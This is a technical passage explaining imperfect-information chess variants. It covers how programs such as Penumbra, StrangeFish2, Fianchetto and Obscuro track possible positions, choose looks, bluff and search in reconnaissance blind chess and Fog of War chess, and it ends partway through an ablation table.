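Accurate weights don't guarantee a good move. In an example from Bertram and colleagues, White knows that a black knight has just left e5 and now threatens the king from either d3 or f3. White has already used this turn's look elsewhere, and the two squares are equally likely. One white pawn can capture on d3 and another on f3. If White tries the wrong capture, the pawn stays where it is, the turn ends and the knight takes the king. White could instead move the king to a square that is safe from the knight on either square.

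| White's move | Value if the knight is on d3 | Value if the knight is on f3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture on d3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Capture on f3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quiet king move | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The king move is clearly the best choice for a player who doesn't know which board is real, even though it isn't the best move on either board. If p is the probability that the knight is on d3, capturing there has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.99 only if p is above 99.5%.

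The program could still miss the king move, because its candidates are only the moves Stockfish ranks highest on each board. The averages are correct, so this isn't strategy fusion. Checking every legal move on every board would fix the problem, but Bertram and colleagues decided against it because it takes too long.

### Modelling what the opponent knows

Clark's program Penumbra, which won JHU/APL's 2020 competition against 33 others, also estimates what the opponent knows. It lists every board that is possible from its own point of view. It represents the opponent's knowledge with a *particle filter*, which stores a belief as a collection of samples, called particles, and replaces those that new observations rule out. Each particle in Penumbra is a guess at the opponent's information set, so it is itself a set of boards. The program keeps 4,096 particles with up to 128 boards each, according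 to the *Appendix for Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Clark, 2021).

When the opponent has acted, Penumbra creates new particles as follows:

1. It picks one of the earlier particles at random.
2. A neural network suggests what an opponent with that information set might do.
3. Penumbra applies this action to every board in the particle. If more than 128 boards result, it keeps a random selection.
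4. It accepts the new particle only if at least one of these boards is also on its own list of possible boards.

Like Parker and colleagues' pool of Kriegspiel positions, the particle filter can run out of consistent samples. If 512 attempts in a row fail to produce one, it uses a particle with a single possible board, as if the opponent knew where every piece was.

The network needs an input of fixed length, but information sets vary in size. Penumbra therefore summarises each set as 104 grids, each with a yes-or-no answer for each of the 64 squares. For example, one grid records where an enemy knight could be, and another records where one must be.

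Penumbra then searches by playing simulated games. Each simulation starts with two sets of boards, a particle for the opponent and a random selection of Penumbra's own possible boards. They share one board, which serves as the true position. On each side's turn, the network suggests a look or a move using only that side's set. The simulated opponent can therefore overlook a hidden queen, as a real one might, which is impossible in determinization. The simulated opponent still knows too much, because its set has at most 128 boards and always includes the true one.

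Clark measured the effect of Penumbra's search by switching it off. The network alone had a rating of 1376, compared with 1747 for the best version with search, a gap at which the stronger player wins about nine games in ten. In an earlier tournament, a bug made the simulations always choose the last legal move on the list, and Penumbra won fewer games than the random program.

Penumbra tries to exploit predictable opponents rather than find an equilibrium. It has separate versions of its network for 11 known opponents, but recognising an opponent doesn't always help. Penumbra did better against StockyInference, one of its test opponents, with its general model of strong players than with the one trained on that program's games.

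### The leading programs of 2022

The 2022 tournament had 18 programs, and each pair played 60 games. Penumbra entered under the name Châteaux and finished fourth. StrangeFish2, by Gino Perrotta, won 905 games, lost 105 and drew 10, and had a winning record against every other program, according to JHU/APL's *NeurIPS 2022 Tournament*.

StrangeFish2 lists all possible boards, but it chooses where to look mainly to improve its next move, not to shrink the list. According to its documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *reconchess-strangefish2*, the program considers each block it could look at and groups the boards by what it would see there. It finds the best move for each group and averages the expected results of those moves, then looks at the block with the highest average. If time is short, it uses a random sample of boards.

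The knight example shows how this differs from minimizing the set. Looking at d3 would halve the set by revealing where the knight is, and White could then make the right capture, worth 1. But the quiet king move is worth 0.99 without any look, so the look adds only 0.01, and StrangeFish2 would probably look somewhere else. If the king had no safe square, White's best average without a look would be 0, so the same look would still halve the set but would add a full point.

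StrangeFish2 can also gain information by moving. It gives extra credit to moves that should eliminate boards, such as sliding a piece across squares where an enemy piece might stand.

Fianchetto, the winner in 2021, came second. It started as a modified version of an earlier StrangeFish, and Kalyanakrishnan (2024), in *On Designing a Winning Agent for Reconnaissance Blind Chess (RBC)*, describes how it improved. The original program estimated how likely a board was from Stockfish's evaluation of it and forgot its previous estimates every turn. Fianchetto carries its belief forward. The new weight of a board is

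the sum, over all previous boards, of previous weight × probability that the opponent would move from there to the new board

Fianchetto removes any board that conflicts with the look and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It gets the move probabilities from Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program. In tests after the 2021 tournament, a version with Leela but without the persistent belief lost to StrangeFish2 by 13–47, while the next version, which had both, won 35–25. A later version also gives some probability to moves that Leela rates as unlikely, so that it isn't completely unprepared for an unexpected attack.

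In the 2022 tournament, StrangeFish2 beat Fianchetto 34–21 with 5 draws. Fianchetto's programmers found that Leela's quick evaluations had led to serious blunders. They changed the program to check the positions that would follow its best few moves, and the new version beat StrangeFish2 300–172 with 28 draws. The tournament result therefore doesn't show that StrangeFish2's method of choosing where to look is better than keeping an accurate belief.

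Kevin, which finished third, keeps a belief over histories that include the opponent's looks. Its neural network learned to predict looks and moves by imitating StrangeFish2. Marmot, which finished seventh, uses a form of Monte Carlo CFR. To be practical, its search starts from the middle of the game and relies on assumptions about the past, so it loses the guarantee of approaching an equilibrium.

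Châteaux beat Fianchetto 42–18, although Fianchetto finished two places higher. Gardner and colleagues say results like this suggest that even strong programs have weaknesses an opponent could learn to exploit. They also conclude that nobody had found a practical search method for this game that opponents couldn't exploit. The 2022 event is the latest in JHU/APL's *RBC Tournament History*.

### Gaining and hiding information in newer work

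In reconnaissance blind chess, looking carries no penalty and stays secret. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025) studies pursuit games in which a player who observes the opponent also reveals their own position. It identifies only one earlier model of this kind, by Huang and Zhu, which has an equilibrium where players periodically observe and then hide. A player in such a game may do better to accept a larger information set for a while than to shrink it at every opportunity.

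In *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games*, Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025) study pursuit games with continuous movement, where it is impossible to list every possible position. Their method represents the possible positions of all players with particles and improves the planned paths step by step. Players that used it moved in ways that gained information about their opponents, and did better than passive players.

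Murphy's *InfoChess* (2026) describes a chess-like game without captures, in which players compete only for information. Players move their pieces to see more of the board, and after each turn they assign probabilities to the squares where the enemy king might be. They score the probability they gave to the correct square, so each player wants to find the other's king and hide their own.

Murphy compared simple programs that differed in how they searched for the opponent's king and hid their own. Programs scored more when they looked where a trained network expected the king to be than when they tried to see as many new squares as possible. Hiding the king where the opponent was least likely to look reduced the opponent's score. A program trained by reinforcement learning beat all of these, but its toughest opponent searched with the trained network and moved its own king at random. Murphy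 suggests the learned program had found a way to exploit the hiding programs because their kings moved less randomly.

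## Fog of War chess: from hundreds of positions to millions and back

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces occupy or can move to, so a move made to attack or defend also changes what both sides can see. In reconnaissance blind chess, looking is a separate step that doesn't use up a move. Jens Bæk Nielsen and Torben Osted invented Fog of War chess in 1989 under the name Dark Chess, and it is now the most popular form of chess with hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm counted 19,150 active players on the Chess.com leaderboard in April 2025.

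### What the players see

The pieces start and move as in ordinary chess. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can legally move to, including any enemy pieces they could capture. The view changes after every move by either side.

Pawns complicate this because they move straight ahead but capture diagonally. If an enemy piece stands directly in front of a pawn, the player learns that the pawn is blocked, but not by which piece. A pawn makes a diagonal square visible only when it can capture something there, so if the square stays hidden, it contains no enemy piece.

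A player wins by capturing the opponent's king. There is no check or checkmate, and players are not told when their king is under attack. A player whose only legal moves expose the king has to make one of them, so stalemate, a draw in ordinary chess, is a loss.

In Fog of War chess, unlike in Kriegspiel, players always know which moves they can make, so they can't learn anything by trying an illegal one. *Fog Of War Chess*, an introduction to the game on Chess.com, says that players who lose a piece see what captured it only if another of their pieces can move to that square.

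### The first move

Chess players write a move as a letter for the piece and the square it goes to, with N for knight and no letter for a pawn. If White opens with 1. a3, a one-square pawn move at the edge of the board, White's pieces can reach only squares on the first four ranks. None of Black's 20 possible replies lands on those ranks, so White can't tell which one Black played, and White's information set has 20 positions.

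If White opens with 1. e4 instead, the pawn can capture on d5 or f5, and White will notice if something blocks it on e5. The move also opens a diagonal for the bishop as far as a6 and one for the queen as far as h5. White can therefore identify seven replies: a6, Na6, b5, d5, e5, f5 and h5. After any other reply, 13 positions remain possible.

The same reasoning gives the figures for other first moves. The last column assumes that all 20 replies are equally likely.

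| First move | Replies White can identify | Positions left otherwise | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| a3 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| c4 | 3 | 17 | 14.6 |
| e3 | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| d4 | 6 | 14 | 10.1 |
| e4 | 7 | 13 | 8.8 |

### What makes the set swell and collapse

The information set grows when the opponent has many possible unseen moves. This happens mostly in closed positions, where pawns block the view of queens, rooks and bishops. Quiet moves behind the pawns then multiply the possible positions each turn. Losing a long-range piece has a similar effect. A queen in the middle of an empty board reveals 27 squares, and the player may lose sight of all of them when the opponent captures it.

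The information set shrinks sharply when a line opens or a queen reaches a square with a good view. Captures can shrink it too, even when the capturing piece stays hidden. Suppose a game begins 1. e4 d5 2. exd5. Black now has 28 legal replies, but only the queen can recapture. If White's pawn disappears, White knows that the black queen is on d5 without seeing it. In the player discussion *What is the best Fog of War strategy ?*, VenemousViper recommends exchanging pieces in enemy territory to glimpse what stands nearby.

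These effects can follow one another quickly, so a set can go from hundreds of positions to millions and back within a few moves. Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro, which has beaten the top-ranked human player, keeps a complete list of the possible positions. The list averaged 17,264 positions over 1,000 games.

Zhang and Sandholm also write that sets often grow as large as a million. Sets of that size can occur on at most about one turn in 58, because any more would by themselves pull the average above 17,264. The games lasted about 58 moves per player, so each player faced at most about one such set per game on average. A program still has to be able to handle a set that large, because it may come at the decisive moment.

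### Two billion positions behind locked pawns

Much larger sets are possible. Suppose both players spend their first eight moves advancing every pawn two squares, so that eight white pawns on the fourth rank face eight black pawns on the fifth. They then move their other pieces around behind the pawns. Neither player can see past the pawns, so as far as White knows, Black's other eight pieces could be anywhere on the 24 squares of the last three ranks.

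One black bishop must be on a light square and the other on a dark one, which gives 12 × 12 possibilities. That leaves 22 squares for the queen, 21 for the king, and then pairs of squares for the two knights and the two rooks. It makes no difference which knight or rook is which, so the total is

12 × 12 × 22 × 21 × (20 × 19 ÷ 2) × (18 × 17 ÷ 2) = 1,933,968,960

or about 2 × 10^9 positions, more than 100,000 times the average in Obscuro's games.

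From Black's point of view, White's pieces could be in just as many arrangements. The common-knowledge set includes every combination of a White arrangement and a Black one, about 4 × 10^18 positions. Listing them all at a billion per second would take more than a century.

Players almost never let this happen, because both want to see what the other is doing. The wall is also easy to break, since each player has 14 possible pawn captures on every turn and both would have to keep declining them.

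### Nine steps between two unlike positions

In poker, two rounds of reasoning about what the other player might hold are enough to reach the whole common-knowledge set. In Fog of War chess, the chain can be much longer. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions that look unrelated, each after two moves per side. The first comes from 1. Nc3 g5 2. Nh3 d5 and the second from 1. Nf3 e5 2. h3 Qh4. One chain of positions that connects them is:

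| | Moves played | Who can't tell it from the next position | What that player can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1. Nc3 g5 2. Nh3 d5 | Black | Whether White began with Nc3 or b3 |
| 2 | 1. b3 g5 2. Nh3 d5 | White | Whether Black's second move was d5 or a6 |
| 3 | 1. b3 g5 2. Nh3 a6 | Black | Whether White's second move was Nh3 or c3 |
| 4 | 1. b3 g5 2. c3 a6 | White | Whether Black began with g5 or h5 |
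| 5 | 1. b3 h5 2. c3 a6 | Black | Whether White's second move was c3 or Nh3 |
| 6 | 1. b3 h5 2. Nh3 a6 | White | Whether Black's second move was a6 or h4 |
| 7 | 1. b3 h5 2. Nh3 h4 | Black | Whether a knight or a pawn is on h3 |
| 8 | 1. b3 h5 2. h3 h4 | White | Whether a pawn or the queen is on h4 |
| 9 | 1. b3 e5 2. h3 Qh4 | Black | Whether White began with b3 or Nf3 |
| 10 | 1. Nf3 e5 2. h3 Qh4 | | |

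In position 1, White knows exactly where everything is, because White's knights attack both pawns that Black has moved. But Black can't see the knight on c3, so Black may think it is position 2. In position 2, White would not see the pawn on d5 and would have to allow for position 3. So in position 1, White already has to consider that Black may think that White thinks it is position 3. Six more steps of the same kind lead to position 9, where Black's queen has invaded, and one more leads to position 10.

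A computer search found that no shorter chain connects the two positions. So if the true position is position 1, "everyone knows that everyone knows … that it is not position 10" is true with eight repetitions of "everyone knows" but false with nine. Common knowledge therefore does not rule out position 10.

Before choosing a move in position 1, a program that used poker's methods would have to find every position connected to position 1, including position 10. Zhang and Sandholm (2021) point out that if each set can have 10^7 members, the positions that the opponent might consider possible can number 10^14 or more after a single step. There is no known shortcut for deciding whether two positions are connected, so a program may have to list the whole set.

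### Calculating, hedging and scouting

When a player's information set is small, Fog of War chess is close to ordinary chess. A player who knows where nearly every piece is can calculate several moves ahead and win by force, often before the opponent notices the danger. A program that is good only at handling uncertainty would miss these chances.

With a large information set, the best move in one position may lose at once in another, so a player has to hedge. In one game against the top-ranked player, Obscuro was losing and moved its queen from g8 through g1, a1 and a7 to a8 to hunt the enemy king. This left its own king undefended. An opponent who could see the queen would easily have stopped the attack or struck first, but this one did neither, and the queen caught the king. Obscuro could have moved the queen straight from a1 to a8. Zhang and Sandholm think it took the extra move because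 a king on b8 could have captured the queen.

A player can also use moves to gather information. In *Fog of War Chess*, a collection of players' tips, Hanibaaal observes that beginners guess where the king is and attack, while advanced players probe first. In *Fog of War*, melkon13 recommends pawns as probes, because little is lost if they are captured, and knights as scouts, because they can jump over whatever blocks the view. Missing enemy knights deserve special attention because a knight can attack a queen without being visible to the queen's owner. Any other piece attacking the queen is visible, since the queen could move back along the same line.

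A player who scouts gives up the chance to use that move for something else. *Reinforcement Learning for Fog of War Chess with Action Space Pruning* (Hashemian, Liu and Sethuraman, 2026) tested how much weight a program should give to scouting. A neural network suggested ten moves, and a short search chose among them. The basic version won 39.7% of its games in a tournament between five simple programs. A version that gave a bonus to moves revealing hidden squares when it picked the ten candidates won 41.7%, a difference that could easily be chance over 1,000 games each. A version whose network was trained to seek out hidden squares won only 33.3%, because it no longer ranked the strongest attacking and defending moves first.

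These were weak programs, but the result agrees with the reconnaissance blind chess tournaments, where the programs with the smallest sets were not the best. Obscuro's first moves also fit. In 10,000 games against itself, it opened with d4 66.4% of the time and c4 29.6%. It chose e4, which reveals more than either, only 1.9% of the time.

### Why hidden moves have to be unpredictable

In poker, the deal keeps a player's cards secret even from an opponent who knows the player's whole strategy. Fog of War chess has no deal, so everything hidden results from a player's own choices. An opponent who can predict those choices can work out where the pieces are and is practically playing ordinary chess. The opponent's information set may still contain a million positions under the rules, but its effective size is one. A player needs a mixed strategy to keep it larger.

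Strong players can favor some moves over others. After White's first move, Black's information set always has 20 positions, but its effective size is only about 2.2 when White plays Obscuro's mixture of openings.

After 1. c4 d5, White can gain by mixing between 2. Qa4 and 2. Nc3. White's first move opened the queen's path to a4, and Black's opened the diagonal from a4 to the black king on e8. Black can't see a queen on a4, so unless Black happens to block the diagonal, the queen takes the king on the next move. The knight move adds a second attacker against the pawn on d5. Black can't see the knight either, and no reply deals with both threats.

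The pawn move 2... c6 blocks the diagonal and protects d5, but if White then takes on d5, both ways of recapturing are risky. Recapturing with the pawn reopens the diagonal to a queen that may be on a4, and recapturing with the queen may lose it to a knight on c3.

A simplified calculation shows why White needs to play Qa4 only occasionally. Suppose that losing the king is as bad for Black as losing five pawns, and that Black can guard either the king or the pawn. If White plays Qa4 with probability q and Nc3 otherwise, Black loses the equivalent of 5q pawns on average by guarding only the pawn, and 1 − q by guarding only the king. White does best when these losses are equal, at q = 1/6, where Black loses five-sixths of a pawn on average either way. Zhang and Sandholm put White's real gain at almost a full pawn. White would gain much less by always playing the same move, because Black could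 prepare for it.

Obscuro answers White's first move with d5 in fewer than 1% of games. Even so, the diagonal decided all ten of its self-play games that lasted six moves or fewer. In each, one player left the king open to a White queen on a4 or a Black queen on a5. Zhang and Sandholm argue that most or all of these games are probably consistent with best play, since a player who always guarded against the queen would give up too much elsewhere. They also attribute White's unusually large advantage to the diagonal. White scored 57.5% in the full 10,000 games, compared with about 55% in ordinary chess.

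### A bluff with a bishop

In another of these games, White knew the exact position, including that a black piece defended d6, but still captured there with an unprotected bishop (Bxd6). The white queen wasn't on d1, where it would have protected the bishop, but Black didn't know that. From Black's point of view, recapturing therefore risked losing the black queen.

Chess players usually count a queen as nine points and a bishop as three. By that count, recapturing would gain Black three points if White was bluffing and lose six if White's queen was on d1. The risk would be worth taking only if Black thought the chance of a queen on d1 was below one in three. As with a bet in Kuhn poker, the bluff works only if White often makes the same capture with the queen on d1.

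In a third example, an endgame with slightly less material, White can give up a rook to draw the black king to e6, then attack it with a bishop from either c4 or h3. If White picks the square at random, Black has to guess where the attack is coming from, and White wins at once half the time. If the attack fails, White is three points down. Zhang and Sandholm think the sacrifice is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but against a weak one, White might do better to play on quietly and wait for mistakes.

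### Endgames: chasing a king in the dark

With only a few pieces left, it becomes possible to prove whether a player can keep track of the opponent's king. This is difficult because the king's possible squares multiply quickly when it moves unseen, from 1 to 49 in three moves in the earlier example of a lone king. In *Endgames in Fog of War Chess*, Gehnen and Stannat prove that a king and queen can still always beat a lone king if the side with the queen moves first and knows where the lone king starts.

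White first brings the king to a corner with the queen beside it. The black king can't safely take the queen, because the white king would recapture. The two pieces then sweep across the board together, and the queen's lines of attack keep the black king from returning to squares White has cleared. This confines the black king to an area of 6 × 8 squares, then 3 × 8, 2 × 8 and finally a single line of 8.

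In ordinary chess, a king and rook always win against a lone king if they move first, but in Fog of War chess they can't force a win from some starting positions. Suppose White drives the black king out of the centre to d2 or e2, but doesn't know which. If White then spends a move bringing its own king closer, the black king may be on d1, d2, e1 or e2 a move later. When the rook covers one file, the black king may be on another, and from there the set of possible squares can grow again or the king can return to the centre. The rook never rules out enough squares at once to offset those that each unseen move adds.

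Two rooks can force a win because they can protect each other and advance as a barrier. In an earlier version of the analysis, Stannat (2026) expects this win to take fewer than 50 moves. The queen method probably takes longer, so a player using it might only draw under the 50-move rule.

These proofs assume that the black king always happens to make the right move. A real defender can't see White's pieces either and would have to guess, so a king and rook may still win many games that they can't win by force.

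## How the program Obscuro searches Fog of War chess

Obscuro lists every position in its information set, searches from a few hundred of them, and accounts for what the opponent may believe in each. It does not compute the common-knowledge set, and it ignores any further levels of what each player thinks the other thinks. Zhang and Sandholm ran the program on a six-core desktop computer for its games against people.

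A turn has five steps:

1. Update the list of every position that fits what Obscuro has observed.
2. Keep the positions from the last search tree that are still possible, and add random ones from the list if there are fewer than 256.
3. Build a subgame from these positions.
4. Solve the subgame and extend it until time runs out.
5. Pick a move from the resulting strategy.

### A full list and a small sample

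Obscuro updates its list in the usual two steps, expanding it for the opponent's hidden move and then deleting what is no longer possible. The list usually has no more than a million members, which fit in memory but are far too many to analyse one by one.

Obscuro therefore starts from the positions in its last search tree that are still possible, which saves it from repeating work. At five seconds per move, the tree had an average of 1,070,552 nodes (points in the game), and about 181,000 of them came from the turn before. If fewer than 256 possible positions remain in the tree, Obscuro draws more from the list at random until it has 256 or the list runs out. In Kriegspiel, one surprising announcement could rule out every position a sampling program held, but Obscuro can always draw new ones because it has the full list.

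A random sample of only 256 positions can still miss something important. If an enemy piece stands on a dangerous square in 1% of the listed positions, the sample will miss it about 8% of the time. At 0.1%, the chance of missing it rises to 77%.

The list contains positions rather than histories, so it doesn't show what the opponent has seen. In every newly drawn position, Obscuro assumes that the opponent knows where every piece is. This is cautious, but less extreme than determinization, because Obscuro still has to use one strategy for all the positions it can't tell apart. The opponent in the search can also lose track of pieces that Obscuro moves from then on. In positions kept from the old tree, the opponent remains uncertain about earlier moves as well.

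### Order-k knowledge

Zhang and Sandholm use a *connectivity graph* to decide which other positions matter. It has a node for each history, and a line joins two histories if at least one player can't tell them apart. The *order-k knowledge set* of an information set contains every history fewer than k steps away from one of its members. The order-1 set is the information set itself. The order-2 set adds every history the opponent might consider possible if any of those members were the true history. If k is large enough, the order-k set is the common-knowledge set.

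In N-matching pennies with N equal to 10, the graph is a single chain:

1 ═ 2 ─ 3 ═ 4 ─ 5 ═ 6 ─ 7 ═ 8 ─ 9 ═ 10

Player 1 can't tell apart two numbers joined by a single line, and player 2 can't tell apart two numbers joined by a double line. Suppose player 1 has narrowed the number down to 4 or 5.

| k | Order-k set | What player 1 knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 5 | The number is in this set |
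| 2 | 3 to 6 | Player 2 knows that it is in this set |
| 3 | 2 to 7 | Player 2 knows that player 1 knows that it is in this set |
| 4 | 1 to 8 | Player 2 knows that player 1 knows that player 2 knows that it is in this set |
| 6 | 1 to 10 | It is common knowledge that it is in this set |

### Dropping distant positions

In *knowledge-limited subgame solving*, which Zhang and Sandholm introduced in 2021, a program discards every history outside a low-order set. Their chess programs keep the order-2 set. In the example, player 1 would keep the numbers 3 to 6 and drop the rest, because player 1 can be sure that player 2 has ruled them out too. In the chain of ten Fog of War positions described earlier, White knows exactly where everything is in position 1, so Obscuro as White would need to consider position 2, which Black can't rule out, but could ignore positions 3 to 10.

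Position 2 matters even though White knows it isn't the actual position. To judge the earlier bluff with an unprotected bishop, for example, the program needs to include positions with the white queen on d1 in its subgame and have a strategy for playing them, because Black can't rule them out.

The 2021 method froze that strategy. In the number example, it would let player 1 change how to play with 4 or 5, but player 1's choices with 3 or 6 would stay the same as in the blueprint. Obscuro uses *knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving*, which recalculates those choices along with everything else.

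Freezing made sense for the 2021 program, which computed equilibria by linear programming and could replace the frozen parts with a few precomputed payoffs, but CFR has to keep those parts in memory anyway. Freezing also restricted the 2021 program to short bluffs, because the frozen positions dropped out of the search once play passed its original depth. Obscuro can extend these positions like any others, so it can plan longer bluffs.

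### Why this is not safe

Knowledge-limited solving can make a good strategy much worse. Zhang and Sandholm proved this in 2021 with a simple game. Player 1 alone sees a random number, say from 1 to 100. Both players then choose heads or tails, and player 2 wins if their choices match, whatever the number is.

Suppose player 1's blueprint is to play heads 52% of the time regardless of the number, which is slightly too often. Player 1 sees the number 17 and solves the subgame with the strategy for the other 99 numbers frozen. The best correction is to always play tails with 17, which lowers the overall frequency of heads to about 51.5%. But player 1 would make the same correction after seeing any other number, so player 1 never plays heads, and player 2 can win every game by playing tails.

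Unfreezing the strategies solves the problem in this game. Player 2 can't tell any of the numbers apart, so the order-2 set already contains all 100 and is the same as the common-knowledge set. In Fog of War chess the two sets usually differ, so Obscuro may rely on a plan for a neighbouring information set that it would never carry out, because if it were in that set it would solve a different subgame. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that their newer method has no worst-case guarantee either.

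The danger may be rare in practice. Tests in 2021 tried the frozen version in nine variants of small standard games, including Kuhn poker. They started from deliberately weak blueprints and solved a subgame at every information set. The amount a perfect opponent could win fell in all nine, by between 1% and 100%. It rose only in a further game, matching pennies with N equal to 100, from 0.0013 to 0.0098 on a scale where a win is worth 1. The largest of these games had about 51,000 nodes, so the tests are only indirect evidence about a game as big as chess.

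The 2021 paper proves that a program can restore safety in two ways. It can use its new solutions only to improve the blueprint for later games, never playing them straight away, or it can solve subgames only at chosen information sets that are far enough apart not to affect one another. A third result is weaker. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, an opponent can exploit the new strategy only by leaving equilibrium play and risking exploitation in return. All three results need a blueprint for the whole game. Obscuro has none, and uses the strategy left over from its previous turn instead.

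*Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a modified version of the frozen method is safe. In medium-sized poker games, the modified method was orders of magnitude faster than methods that use the common-knowledge set. The paper also introduces a version that restricts what the opponent can do. Adding this version to a program made it play a two-player form of Mahjong significantly better.

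Zhang and Sandholm decided against using the safe version in Obscuro. The safe version requires the new strategy to do at least as well as the old one against every strategy the opponent might use, which is much stricter than holding each opposing information set to its old value. The new strategy therefore has to stay close to the blueprint, which in Obscuro is often poor, especially deep in the tree, where it is based on very little search. The safe version also drops everything outside the player's own information set, so it would rule out long bluffs. Zhang and Sandholm add that safety is hard even to define here, because neither strategy covers the whole game.

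### Setting targets for the opponent

Obscuro builds its subgame with the two methods from poker, Resolve and Maxmargin. For each of the opponent's information sets, both methods compare the opponent's result with a target, which Obscuro normally takes from its previous search. For a newly sampled position, the target is the value that the chess program Stockfish gives the position or the value Obscuro expected before this turn, whichever is worse for Obscuro. Without this limit, Obscuro might expect to win every position that a player who could see the whole board would win.

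If Obscuro can keep the opponent from exceeding any target, it uses Maxmargin to look for the largest improvement it can make everywhere. Otherwise it uses Resolve, because Maxmargin would then optimize only for the situation that is worst for Obscuro, which is too pessimistic after a surprise. Resolve gives weight to all the situations where Obscuro falls short. Half of the weight is the same for every opposing information set, and the other half depends on how likely each one was according to the last search. Obscuro can switch between the methods several times during a single search.

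Researchers used to regard Maxmargin as strictly better than Resolve. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, show that Resolve's best solutions can beat every Maxmargin solution, as in Coin Toss. They also warn that both methods may give poor results with a poor blueprint, because both guarantee only that the result will be no worse than the blueprint. The warning also applies to Obscuro, which lacks even that guarantee.

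### Growing the tree

Obscuro can't search to the end of the game, so it has to decide which continuations to examine. It adapts *growing-tree CFR*, an algorithm from *Student of Games* that alternates between using CFR to improve both players' strategies in the current tree and using those strategies to choose where to add nodes.

The original algorithm grows a tree of public situations and, at each one, has to list every private situation a player could be in. This would be impractical in Fog of War chess, where so little is public, so Obscuro grows a tree of individual histories instead. It runs a fast variant of CFR on one processor thread while two others add nodes. When time is nearly up, the program stops adding nodes and lets CFR continue for a little longer.

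To find a place to add nodes, Obscuro plays through the tree from the top, with one of the players exploring. Half of the time, the explorer picks at random among the moves that have any probability in its current strategy. The rest of the time, it picks the move with the highest value of

estimated value + v × √N ÷ (1 + n)

where v measures how much the move's estimated value has varied, N is how often the search has reached this information set, and n is how often it has explored the move. Suppose N is 100. A move with an estimated value of 0.2, a variation of 0.1 and 60 trials scores about 0.22. A move with an estimated value of only 0.1 but a variation of 0.4 and 3 trials scores 1.1, so the search explores it first.

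The other player follows its current CFR strategy without exploring. The two players swap roles after each expansion. In *Student of Games*, both explore at once. One-sided exploration is enough to find an equilibrium because the search only has to check what happens when one player departs from the current strategy. It can ignore parts of the tree that play reaches only if both players depart from it. Zhang and Sandholm prove that with unlimited time, the average strategies still approach an equilibrium in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

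Obscuro plays its latest strategy rather than the average. CFR has no proven guarantee for the latest strategy, but Zhang and Sandholm measured its gap from equilibrium within the search tree as typically about half a pawn. At five seconds per move, Obscuro looked an average of 10.7 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves.

### Borrowing Stockfish's judgement

When Obscuro expands a node, it adds every position that could come next and evaluates each one with Stockfish 14, searching one move deep. It then compresses the values to between −1 and 1, because a player who is far ahead gains little from another pawn. On the 2021 program's version of this scale, a three-pawn lead maps to 0.46 and a twelve-pawn lead to 0.96.

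These values assume that both players can see the whole board. That assumption is unsound in theory, for the same reason that a single pair of poker hands has no value of its own. Zhang and Sandholm (2021) argue that it does little harm in this game because a position's value depends mostly on how many pieces each side has left, which both players know. They also expect the problem to shrink as the search gets deeper.

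Obscuro also uses Stockfish to give CFR a starting point. CFR usually starts by giving every move equal probability, which would make a sound position look terrible if only one of 30 moves avoids losing the queen. Obscuro instead starts with all the probability on the move Stockfish rates highest, and CFR adjusts the probabilities from there.

### Limiting the randomness

A Fog of War player has to be unpredictable, but Obscuro randomizes less than its computed strategy does. If it is using Resolve when the search ends, it always plays the most probable move. If it is using Maxmargin, it chooses among at most three moves. All but the most probable must be *stable*, meaning that they had a positive probability in every CFR iteration during the second half of the thinking time.

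Suppose the strategy gives five moves probabilities of 45%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and all of them are stable except the third. Obscuro drops the third move because it is unstable and the fifth because it keeps at most three moves. It adds their combined 20% to the most probable move, so it plays the remaining three with probabilities of 65%, 25% and 10%. This keeps Obscuro from playing a bad move that happened to have some probability when time ran out.

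### When the set jumps or collapses

The number of possible positions has a large effect on some steps of Obscuro's turn and hardly any on others.

| Step | The set grows from 300 to 3 million | The set shrinks from 3 million to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| List | Needs 10,000 times as much memory | The program has to go through millions of positions once more, then has a short list |
| Sample | 256 positions cover less than 0.01% of the set | 256 positions cover 85% of the set |
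| Subgame | Old positions still fit but represent few of the possibilities | The new observation may rule out every position in the old tree |
| Search | Takes about as long, because it starts from a similar number of positions | Much closer to ordinary chess, with more time for each possibility |
| Move | Has to work across many different positions | Obscuro may have to use Resolve after a surprise, and then doesn't randomize |

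When Obscuro loses the whole tree, all the positions in the subgame are new, so it assumes that the opponent knows exactly where everything is. It then can't exploit anything the opponent failed to see before that turn, even if the opponent is really as uncertain as before. A bluff can rely only on moves that Obscuro makes later in the search.

### Results against people and programs

Obscuro played 1,000 games against the 2021 program, which had been the strongest until then. It won 834, drew 33 and lost 133, for a score of 85.1%. It also won all 1,000 of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

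Obscuro then played 117 games against people with Chess.com ratings between 1450 and 2006. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 games for reasons such as disconnections, opponents leaving early or opponents clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the other 100 and lost 3. Even if it had lost all 17 excluded games, it would still have won 83% of the total.

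Finally, Obscuro played 20 games at the same speed against the player ranked first in Fog of War blitz on Chess.com in August 2024, who was rated 2318. The match took two days, so the player had a night to study the first ten games. Obscuro won 16–4. If the two were equally strong, a result at least this one-sided would occur in only about 1.2% of such matches (p = 0.0118). Obscuro was therefore very probably the stronger player, but the result is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. In 2021, its predecessor had lost 9–1 to the top-ranked player of the time, often gaining a large advantage and then losing it in the endgame by playing too pessimistically.

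### What each technique contributes

Zhang and Sandholm also tested Obscuro against versions of itself that each had one technique switched off. The games were played at five seconds per move, and a draw counted as half a win.

| Match | Won–drawn–lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obscuro v version that randomizes among all stable moves | 662–79–259 | 70.2% |
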